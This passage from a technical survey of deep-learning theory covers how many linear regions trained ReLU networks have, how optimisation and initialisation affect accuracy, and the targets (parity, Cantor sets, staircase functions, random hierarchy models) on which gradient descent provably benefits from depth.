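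Sometimes training has no best weights to find, because the error can get arbitrarily close to its infimum but never reach it. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026) proves that this can happen even for continuous targets. The weights must then grow without bound as the error approaches the infimum, since a bounded sequence of weights would have a limit point that attains the infimum.

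### A training scheme with a guarantee

Adcock and Dexter also proved what they call a practical existence theorem. Its hidden layers have fixed weights that make them compute approximate polynomials, and training adjusts only the output weights, with the same kind of penalty as in compressed sensing. This makes the training problem convex. For analytic targets, the uniform error is then at most

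C · exp(−γ · s^(1/d)),

where s is about √m, up to logarithms, and C and γ depend on the target and on d. Compressed sensing has the same guarantee.

The error falls faster than any power of 1/m, but the exponent still depends on the dimension d. For d = 8, doubling the number of correct digits the formula guarantees takes 2^16 = 65,536 times as many samples. Adcock and Dexter don't claim that the scheme is practical or numerically stable. The scheme also lacks the flexibility that let ordinary networks handle the jump function.

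Later theorems improve the guarantee. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) describes versions for other activation functions and for infinitely many variables, with near-optimal rates in the number of samples. *Optimal deep learning of holomorphic operators between Banach spaces* (2024) replaces the special loss with ordinary least squares and roughly doubles the exponent of m in one part of the error bound. *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples* (2025) proves a least-squares result for functions with most of their energy in a limited band of frequencies. These theorems concern minimisers of the training loss in specially designed families of networks, so they don't explain what gradient descent does in an ordinary fully connected network.

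### How many linear regions do trained networks have?

The sawtooth squares numbers accurately because it has exponentially many linear pieces. So we can check whether trained networks use depth in the same way by counting their linear regions, the parts of the input space on which a network computes a single linear function.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that for random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, however many layers they form. They then trained networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95–98% and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started very close to the number of units and stayed near that value throughout training, dipping slightly early on and then recovering.

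Their second paper extends the bound to more input variables. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that a random network with n ≥ d units has on average at most

(T · n)^d / d!

regions per unit of volume in a sufficiently large cube. The constant T depends on how steep the units' inputs are and how tightly the constant terms cluster. Apart from T, this is about the number of regions into which n random hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space, so on average a deep network has no more regions than a network with one hidden layer.

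A short calculation explains the result in one dimension. Suppose a unit receives z(x) and switches on when z(x) exceeds a random threshold b. A new region begins wherever z(x) crosses b. If the probability density of b is at most C, whatever the other weights are, the expected number of crossings on an interval is at most

C · ∫ |z′(x)| dx.

With ordinary initial weights the slopes are moderate, so each unit adds only a few linear regions. In the sawtooth network, the integral of the slope's absolute value over the input interval doubles with each fold.

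Hanin and Rolnick also showed that the sawtooth is fragile. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and constant terms, the number of pieces fell sharply. Noise can leave pieces too short to reach the next tent's bend, and each fold doubles any earlier error.

The theorem doesn't rule out that training could find a sawtooth, because T is exponentially large near those weights, but experiments suggest that it doesn't. In the second paper, Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task for which more regions should help. The network started with about 4,608 regions, as the formula n²/2 predicts for 96 units. Memorising more points increased the number only by a small factor, and changing the learning rate made little difference. Training essentially failed on the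 hardest version, perhaps because the network was too small.

### Why few regions can be enough

A small number of regions limits accuracy on some tasks. A network with 50 units and 51 equal regions on [0, 1] approximates x² with a maximum error of at least 1/(8 · 51²), or about 0.00005. The construction with ten sawtooths also has 50 units, but its error is about 200 times smaller. If training creates only about one region per unit, the trained network cannot achieve the exponential rate.

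But an error of 0.00005 is smaller than most of the errors in Adcock and Dexter's experiments, so a shortage of regions doesn't explain those larger errors. A classifier may need less precision, since it only has to put each input on the correct side of a boundary.

Having many linear regions also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The network with 96 units has about 4,608 regions in the plane but only 2,241 weights. Choosing a separate linear function on each region would take 13,824 numbers, so most regions can't be adjusted independently. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which the number of regions dropped late in training while the network became more robust to adversarial changes in its inputs. It also cites a proposal to replace the exact count of regions with a more robust measure.

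### Keeping the folds during training

We can also start training from a network that already folds its input. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, use tents whose peaks can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They first train the peak positions a_i instead of the raw weights. Any such positions give 2^L pieces after L layers, so this stage of training can't destroy the folds. The network adds up the resulting waves with sizes s_i that satisfy

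s_{i+1} = s_i · (1 − a_{i+1}) · a_{i+2}.

This condition is necessary for the sum to approach a function with a continuous derivative as depth increases. If every peak is at 1/2, each wave is a quarter the size of the previous one, as in Yarotsky's approximation of x². After this stage, ordinary training adjusts all the weights freely.

Milkert and colleagues tested networks with five hidden layers of four units each on 500 evenly spaced points. The table gives the lowest mean-square error from 30 runs (the square root of the reported loss).

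| Target on [0, 1] | Ordinary random start | Folded start, ordinary training | Folds kept in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 0.0046 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| x¹¹ | 0.0047 | 0.0043 | 0.0009 |
| quarter of a sine wave | 0.0067 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| tanh(3x) | 0.0076 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |

The full method reduced the error by a factor of 5 to 30. The average error over all runs fell by much more, because about half of the ordinary runs collapsed. In these runs, every unit in at least one layer output zero, which blocks the gradient. The method also helped with only ten training points. The best error between the points fell from 0.016 to 0.0024 for x³, but only from 0.046 to 0.026 for x¹¹.

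These results show that ordinary training was failing, but not that the curves need exponentially many pieces. By a standard estimate, 20 well-placed straight pieces approximate each of the four curves with a mean-square error of 0.0001 to 0.0002. A single hidden layer of 20 units can produce these pieces, so a shallow network with the same number of units could do at least as well. The ordinary deep networks did no better on x³ than about five well-placed pieces would. The 500 samples were also enough for such a simple curve, so the failure was in the optimisation. An advantage from depth would show only in larger networks, as in the comparison for x².

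Milkert and colleagues combined two of these networks to approximate a function of two variables, the cube of the distance from the origin. The loss fell from 1.5 × 10^(−4) to 3.5 × 10^(−6). They also replaced the fully connected layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and retrained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The modified network was ahead early on, but this lead is hard to interpret because the two versions used different learning rates. Both ended with comparable accuracy, slightly above the original 73.3%. They suggest that classification may not need such precise boundaries.

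### Better optimisers and more digits

In *BWLer*, Liu, Baig and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train networks of tanh units on 100 random samples of functions such as sin(4x). They report that the relative error levelled off near 10^(−8), far above the limit of double precision. A figure caption gives the same number as an average squared error, which would mean only about four correct digits. Using over 1,000 times as many weights reduced the error only by a factor of 10 to 100. With the same samples, 20 to 50 polynomials brought the error close to the limit of double precision.

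Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network architecture, but they trained every network with Adam, so this test doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of optimisation. They also used a network to supply only the values at a fixed set of points, and interpolated between them with a polynomial. The average squared error then fell by a factor of more than 100,000, so the same type of network can produce much more accurate values than the plateau suggests.

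In *SUPN*, Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025) show how much the optimiser can matter. After 1,000 passes of Adam on samples of |x|, they continued with Adam, BFGS (which estimates curvature from successive gradients) or a Newton-type method that uses second derivatives directly. The Newton-type method reached a lower training loss in far fewer passes, both for ordinary deep networks and for their own design, which applies tanh to a polynomial. *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025) also describes strong evidence that curvature information helps in scientific problems. Across more than 16,000 models that Morrow and colleagues trained with one, two or ten inputs, their design often had lower and more consistent errors than deep networks of similar size. They note that the design doesn't remove the curse for general functions, because the number of polynomial terms can grow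 rapidly with d.

Some results directly show optimisation failing. *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025) reports on ten trained ReLU networks at each of several depths. Networks with eight hidden layers had a higher average squared error than those with one or two. The lowest possible error can't rise with depth, because σ leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged, so extra layers of the same width can pass on the earlier outputs. The higher average must therefore come from training. The uniform error was considerably lower at depth eight, though, so whether depth helped depended on the error measure.

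Limited precision doesn't by itself prevent a ReLU network from being accurate. Ignoring rounding errors, the sawtooth approximation of x² with 11 folds has an error of 2^(−24), roughly the limit of single precision. With 25 folds, the error is 2^(−52), roughly the limit of double precision. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) cites a proof that ReLU networks computed in floating-point arithmetic can represent any floating-point function on a bounded domain. That proof makes simplifying assumptions about how computers do the arithmetic.

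Another approach, used in *HiPreNets* (2025), is to train one network on the target, rescale the remaining error, train another network on that, and repeat. If each stage cuts the error to 1% of its previous size, three stages cut it to one millionth. The method works only if each new network reduces the error, and a poor local minimum can prevent this. The errors fell in all the reported experiments, but there is no proof that they always will.

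Even perfect optimisation couldn't maintain that pace for every target in the smoothness class. Adding stages of equal size side by side increases W but not L, so the VC bound limits the approximation rate to r/d, up to logarithms. For the hardest functions, each new stage therefore removes a smaller and smaller share of the error.

None of these experiments demonstrates the double rate in a trained ReLU network. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, that rate requires about W² linear pieces in the worst case, but the trained networks that Hanin and Rolnick examined had about one piece per unit along a line.

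## On which targets can gradient descent be proved to make use of depth?

The trained networks that Hanin and Rolnick examined never developed the folds of a sawtooth. On some heavily folded targets, gradient descent provably fails even when the network is large enough to represent the target exactly. Unlike these, the targets on which it provably benefits from depth have structure that can be partly detected from simple statistics of the data.

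### A gradient that vanishes on the Cantor set

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies networks that classify points on fractals. Its main example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of [0, 1], then the middle third of each remaining interval, and so on. After n rounds, 2^n intervals are left. Points in these intervals are labeled y = 1, and points in the gaps are labeled y = −1. In the hardest version, all the negative examples come from gaps made in the last round, so each of the 2^(n−1) intervals from the previous round has a negative middle third between two positive ones.

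A deep network can fold the left and right thirds on top of each other, discard the middle and repeat. For n = 50, a network with 100 hidden layers of 10 units classifies every point correctly. To do the same, a network with one hidden layer has to change sign 2^50 times, so it needs about 10^15 units.

Now suppose we train the deep network g with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), a standard loss for classifiers. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz start from small random weights, for which g(x) lies between −1 and 1. The loss is therefore 1 − y·g(x), and its derivative with respect to a weight θ is the average of

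−y · ∂g/∂θ.

After 49 rounds, the remaining intervals have a total length of about 2 × 10^(−9), so it is very unlikely that any unit switches on or off inside one of them. If no unit switches inside an interval, ∂g/∂θ is a straight line in x there. Each interval has as many positive examples as negative ones, and the two groups have the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. For a network with 100 hidden layers of 100 units, the theorem shows that, with probability at least 99%, the gradient is exactly zero and gradient descent never changes the parameters.

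If some negative examples come from larger gaps, the gradient is no longer zero, but its entries are at most five times the share of examples in gaps from the first n′ rounds, where n′ grows only logarithmically with the network's size.

The theorem concerns the exact gradient at a random starting point. A gradient computed from a finite sample is slightly different from zero, so in practice the weights would move. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the loss is flat almost everywhere and that these moves are very unlikely to help. Their theorem also doesn't cover starting points that already contain folds, as Milkert and colleagues' do.

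They also trained networks on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds, using 50,000 examples. When the negative examples were spread evenly over gaps of all sizes, wide networks of depth five reached almost zero error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply as more of the negative examples came from the finest gaps. On the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal, the location of the negative examples made no difference once the network was wide enough.

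### If a shallow network can do no better than guessing

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient descent on a network of any depth fails to learn a target if shallow networks cannot do noticeably better than guessing on it. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for inputs uniform on the unit cube.

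They consider a sequence of targets f₁, f₂, … with the same number of inputs d, such as sawtooths with more and more teeth. Suppose that networks with two hidden layers, even of a width that grows faster than any power of n, achieve a hinge loss on f_n that is only negligibly lower than that of always outputting zero, where negligible means smaller than one over any power of n. Then gradient descent on a network of any depth also makes only negligible progress, if the number of weights, the number of steps and the step size are all at most polynomial in n.

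The part of the gradient that depends on the target is the correlation between f_n and ∂g/∂θ. With ordinary random initialization, ∂g/∂θ is a function of x with moderate slope, so a network with two hidden layers can approximate it. If f_n were noticeably correlated with ∂g/∂θ, it would also be correlated with that shallow network, which contradicts the assumption. The gradient is therefore tiny throughout a neighbourhood of the starting point, and the weights hardly leave that neighbourhood.

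Telgarsky's alternating labels satisfy the assumption, so gradient descent from a standard initialization cannot learn them, even with a network deep enough to represent them.

The theorem assumes smooth units, so it doesn't directly cover ReLU networks, though Malach and colleagues expect that it can be extended to them. It also requires the exact gradient over all inputs, a fixed number of inputs, and targets with slopes exponential in d. A comparable theorem for stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time would probably need assumptions from cryptography, because Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that this method can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if the network is designed for the purpose.

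The theorem only requires a shallow network to do slightly better than guessing, so gradient descent could still need a deep network to reach high accuracy.

### Parity

A target can also be hard for gradient descent to learn even when a shallow network can represent it easily. Suppose each input is 1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of the d inputs. This is called the parity function of those k inputs, because it depends only on whether the number of −1s among them is even or odd. The sum of the k inputs determines their product, so a single hidden layer of k ReLU units can compute the target. The target is hard to learn because the learner doesn't know which k inputs matter.

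If all input strings are equally likely, the products of different subsets are uncorrelated. For any function h, the squares of its correlations with all these products add up to at most the average of h². With h = ∂g/∂θ, the squared correlation averaged over all possible targets is at most the average of h² divided by the number of subsets. For k = 5 and d = 128, there are about 265 million subsets, so the gradient is nearly the same for almost all of them and contains almost no information about which one is correct.

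Other methods can find the subset from the available data. If we write the inputs and outputs as 0s and 1s, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than d random examples usually determine the solution. Gradient descent cannot use this method because it works with averages. Malach and colleagues state that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn parities, whatever type of network it returns. Such algorithms receive only approximate averages over the data.

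Changing the input distribution slightly can remove the difficulty. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) reports experiments in which a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units was trained on a parity of five out of 128 inputs. Training failed completely on uniform inputs but reached a perfect solution when each input was 1 with probability 0.6.

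With these biased inputs, each relevant input has a covariance of about 0.0015 with the label, and the irrelevant inputs have zero covariance with it. Estimating a covariance this small takes on the order of 400,000 samples, but the learner can test the inputs one at a time instead of searching 265 million subsets.

### Boolean trees and balls

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz turned this observation into a theorem about binary trees of logic gates. Their network has the same tree, with a small ReLU network in place of each gate, and they train it one layer at a time, starting at the inputs. They assume that the inputs are independent, that none is nearly constant, and that the correlation between the label and each gate that affects the output exceeds the label's average by some fixed margin. Under these assumptions, training reaches zero error with high probability, using polynomially many samples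 and steps.

Some trees of AND and OR gates require exponentially many units in a network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. On some input distributions, the layer-by-layer method recovers such trees exactly. Gradient-based training can therefore find a deep network for a target that no shallow network of moderate size can represent. But the network's connections already match the target's tree, so training only has to find the gates.

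Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, proved a separation that doesn't need a known tree. Their target is 1 inside a ball of radius between 1 and 2 around the origin and 0 outside it, and the inputs have a radially symmetric distribution. For one heavy-tailed distribution of this kind, a network with one hidden layer needs width exponential in the input dimension d to bring the root-mean-square error below a constant times 1/d².

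The stronger network also has one hidden layer, but it clips the final weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. Its hidden weights are random, and gradient descent trains only the output weights. Because the random weights are spread evenly over all directions, a suitable combination of many units depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. Clipping then makes the output nearly constant on each side of the boundary.

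Safran and Lee prove that gradient descent finds suitable output weights with width, samples and steps all polynomial in d and 1/ε. For a root-mean-square error of ε, their bound on the number of samples is of order

ε^(−30),

times a polynomial in d and a logarithm. The theorem also requires at least 12,000^4 units, or about 2 × 10^16, and so more than 10^52 samples. They made no attempt to reduce the constants. The theorem shows that training can benefit from a second nonlinearity, but the hidden layer learns nothing from the data.

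### Staircase functions

A staircase function is a sum of products in which each product adds one input to the previous one, such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅,

where each input is again 1 or −1. The last term alone is a parity function. With 100 inputs there are about 75 million products of five inputs, so finding it directly would be very difficult.

The earlier terms make the search much shorter. Among the 100 single inputs, only x₁ is correlated with the target. After finding x₁, the learner can test its products with the other 99 inputs, of which only x₁x₂ is correlated with the target. The learner can find all five terms this way in at most 490 tests.

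Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors proved in 2021 that a specially designed deep network can learn staircase functions in polynomial time with layer-by-layer stochastic gradient descent. Each layer can build new products from those that earlier layers found. Danhofer and colleagues note that many decision trees have a similar staircase structure if each input has its own randomly chosen bias. As with biased parities, a small change in the distribution can add the missing lower-order terms.

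### Hierarchical polynomials

Similar results hold for real-valued inputs. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied targets such as

f(x) = tanh((a₁P(w₁·x) + … + a_kP(w_k·x))/√k),

where the inputs are independent Gaussian variables, the w_i are k = √d perpendicular directions, and P(z) = (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z). The target first reduces d inputs to √d numbers, then to a single number, and finally applies tanh.

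For d = 10,000, their counting argument gives the following numbers of samples, ignoring constants.

| Method | What it can learn | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | quadratic part of f | 10^8 |
| Kernel method | cubic part of f | 10^12 |
| One hidden layer | the 100 directions and a cubic approximation | 10^6 |
| One hidden layer | the next correction | 10^12 |
| Two hidden layers | the whole function | 10^6 |

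A kernel method fits a linear combination of fixed functions, and it has to do so in all 10,000 dimensions. A network with one hidden layer can find the 100 relevant directions, but then it also uses fixed functions to fit a polynomial. A network with two hidden layers can learn the sum inside tanh as a new feature, and then it only has to fit a function of one variable.

Dandi and colleagues proved the result for two hidden layers under some technical conditions. If there are d^a directions and P has degree p, the first layer needs on the order of d^(1+a) samples and the second needs d^(pa), up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponents. However, tanh violates one of the conditions because its average product with z³ − 3z is not zero, so the evidence for this target comes from the counting argument and from simulations. In the simulations, a network with two hidden layers started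 to learn at about d^1.5 samples and reached a lower error than the best possible for one hidden layer.

Earlier theorems covered functions of a single quadratic expression in the inputs. Dandi and colleagues report that the first of these theorems required about d⁴ samples and a later one about d². For their own targets with more levels, they prove only that one more layer can learn the next feature if the layers below have already learned theirs perfectly.

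Depth does not help if the outer function hides the inner features. For example, the theorem excludes the sign of the product of three features, which behaves like a parity function.

### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a target with any number of levels. To generate an example, we start with one of c class labels and replace it with a pair of symbols, chosen at random from the q pairs allowed for that label. We then replace each symbol in the same way with one of its own q pairs. After ℓ rounds we have d = 2^ℓ symbols, which are the input from which the learner has to recover the label.

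The lists of allowed pairs are random but the same for all examples, and no pair stands for more than one symbol. Pairs that stand for the same symbol are called synonyms. If the learner can identify the synonyms at the lowest level, it can replace each pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the input. Repeating this ℓ times gives the label.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks with stochastic gradient descent and found that they learn the task with about

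m = c · q^ℓ

samples. Since q^ℓ = d^(log₂ q), this number is polynomial in d when q is fixed. In their experiments with two levels, networks with one hidden layer needed a number of samples proportional to the number of all possible inputs. The table shows how the two quantities grow when there are eight classes, eight symbols at each level and eight pairs for each symbol.

| Levels | d | Samples for a deep network, c · q^ℓ | Possible inputs |
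|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | about 17 million |
| 5 | 32 | 262,144 | about 8 × 10^28 |

A counting argument explains the formula. Synonyms occur equally often in each class, while other pairs usually differ in how often they occur, so a learner can recognise synonyms by counting. For a given class, there are q^ℓ sequences of choices that lead down to the first pair of the input. With v symbols at each level, these sequences end in qv different pairs, so each pair has about q^ℓ/(qv) sequences leading to it. Because the lists are random, this number varies by about its square root, which is a relative difference of

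√(qv/q^ℓ).

Among m samples, about m/(cqv) belong to that class and start with that pair, so the relative sampling error is about √(cqv/m). This error falls below the real differences once m exceeds c · q^ℓ.

The trained networks seem to use this information. At about the same number of samples, their hidden layers stopped responding to swaps between synonymous pairs. In another experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the lists so that each pair was equally common in every class. This version generalises parity, and deep networks performed close to chance even when trained on over 90% of all possible inputs.

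They also estimate that CIFAR-10, with ten classes, should need between 1,000 and 30,000 images, comparable to what modern networks need. But this estimate assumes three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which they considered reasonable but did not measure.

### A proof for deep networks

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a convolutional network with ℓ trained layers can learn the model with q^ℓ samples, up to smaller factors. The result holds if every allowed pair is reasonably common and pairs that aren't synonyms lead to noticeably different class probabilities, even if the lists of pairs aren't random.

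Ren and colleagues train the lowest layer to predict the label from the first pair alone. The best prediction is the list of class probabilities given that pair, which is the same for synonyms. A fixed nonlinear map then sends nearly equal lists to nearly equal vectors and clearly different lists to almost perpendicular ones. The next layer therefore receives effectively clean symbols, and training repeats one level up. The training problem is convex at each level, and they show that the errors stay under control from one layer to the next.

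They verify their assumptions for random lists when the number of symbols, the number of synonyms and the size of the groups (pairs in the version above) all grow like log d. The exponential lower bound for shallow networks is still a conjecture based on experiments and heuristic arguments, so their theorem proves only half of the separation.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that residual networks trained layer by layer can learn another class of deep hierarchies. Ren and colleagues point out that the theorem's training data include the correct intermediate results, which makes the task much easier. Favero found that diffusion models also need only polynomially many samples to learn to generate new examples from the random hierarchy model.

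### How the proofs differ from ordinary training

In all these positive results, a low-level part of the target has a detectable correlation with the final output. The learner can find this part before learning anything about the higher levels, which makes the remaining problem smaller. Compositional sparsity alone doesn't guarantee such a correlation, since parity is also a composition of two-input parts.

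The proofs also simplify training considerably.

| Target | What simple correlations reveal | Departures from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Trees of logic gates | the gates nearest the inputs | the network copies the known tree; layer-by-layer updates |
| Balls | the distance from the origin | frozen hidden layer; radially symmetric inputs |
| Staircase functions | x₁, then x₁x₂, and so on | specially designed network; layer-by-layer updates |
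| Hierarchical polynomials | the relevant directions | Gaussian inputs; new samples for each step; a single rescaled gradient step for the second layer |
| Random hierarchy model | which groups are synonyms | known group size; fixed cosine and sine features between layers; each layer sees only the first group |

Ordinary deep networks are difficult to analyse because their layers interfere with each other during training, and training one layer at a time prevents this. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz cite experiments in which layer-by-layer training performed nearly as well as ordinary training on ImageNet, so it is more than a mathematical convenience. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained all layers together and still observed the c · q^ℓ law.

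But layer-by-layer training can fail if a lower layer approximates parts of the target that belong to higher levels. Ren and colleagues cite an example by Allen-Zhu and Li, who studied nested quadratic functions. In their proof, the higher layers have to correct errors in the lower ones during training, which requires a highly specialised algorithm.

### Why staying close to the starting weights does not help

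There is a setting in which we can analyse the training of all layers together. If a network is very wide and its weights have a suitable scale, each weight barely changes during training. The network is then close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀,

g(x; θ) ≈ g(x; θ₀) + Σ_i (θ_i − θ₀_i) · ∂g/∂θ_i(x; θ₀).

The functions ∂g/∂θ_i on the right are fixed before training starts, so training only adjusts their coefficients. With a squared loss, this is a convex problem, and gradient descent solves it. Researchers call this setting the kernel regime, or lazy training.

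Training is convex in the kernel regime, but the network cannot learn new features. It therefore cannot use the first part of a staircase to build the next one, or replace synonyms with a single symbol. Barron's lower bound for fixed lists of functions also applies, so the network suffers from the curse of dimensionality on Barron's class. In experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, deep networks in this regime also suffered from the curse on the random hierarchy model, even when their connections matched the hierarchy.

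*Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks* (Welper, 2023) applies such an analysis to smooth functions. The theorem covers deep networks with smooth units, trained on the exact mean-square error over a sphere, and assumes a property of the kernel that Welper checked only numerically. The approximation rate is lower than for classical methods and still depends on d. For functions with almost half a derivative in ten dimensions, the guaranteed exponent in the width is at best about 0.009, while Welper would expect 0.05 from a classical method. Halving the error bound therefore requires multiplying the width by about 2^112 instead of 2^20.

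Fixed features are enough for some targets. Favero showed that very wide convolutional networks with fixed features can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the target is local, meaning it depends on small patches of the input. The features then only need to match the size of the patches, and the network's connections can ensure this before training begins.
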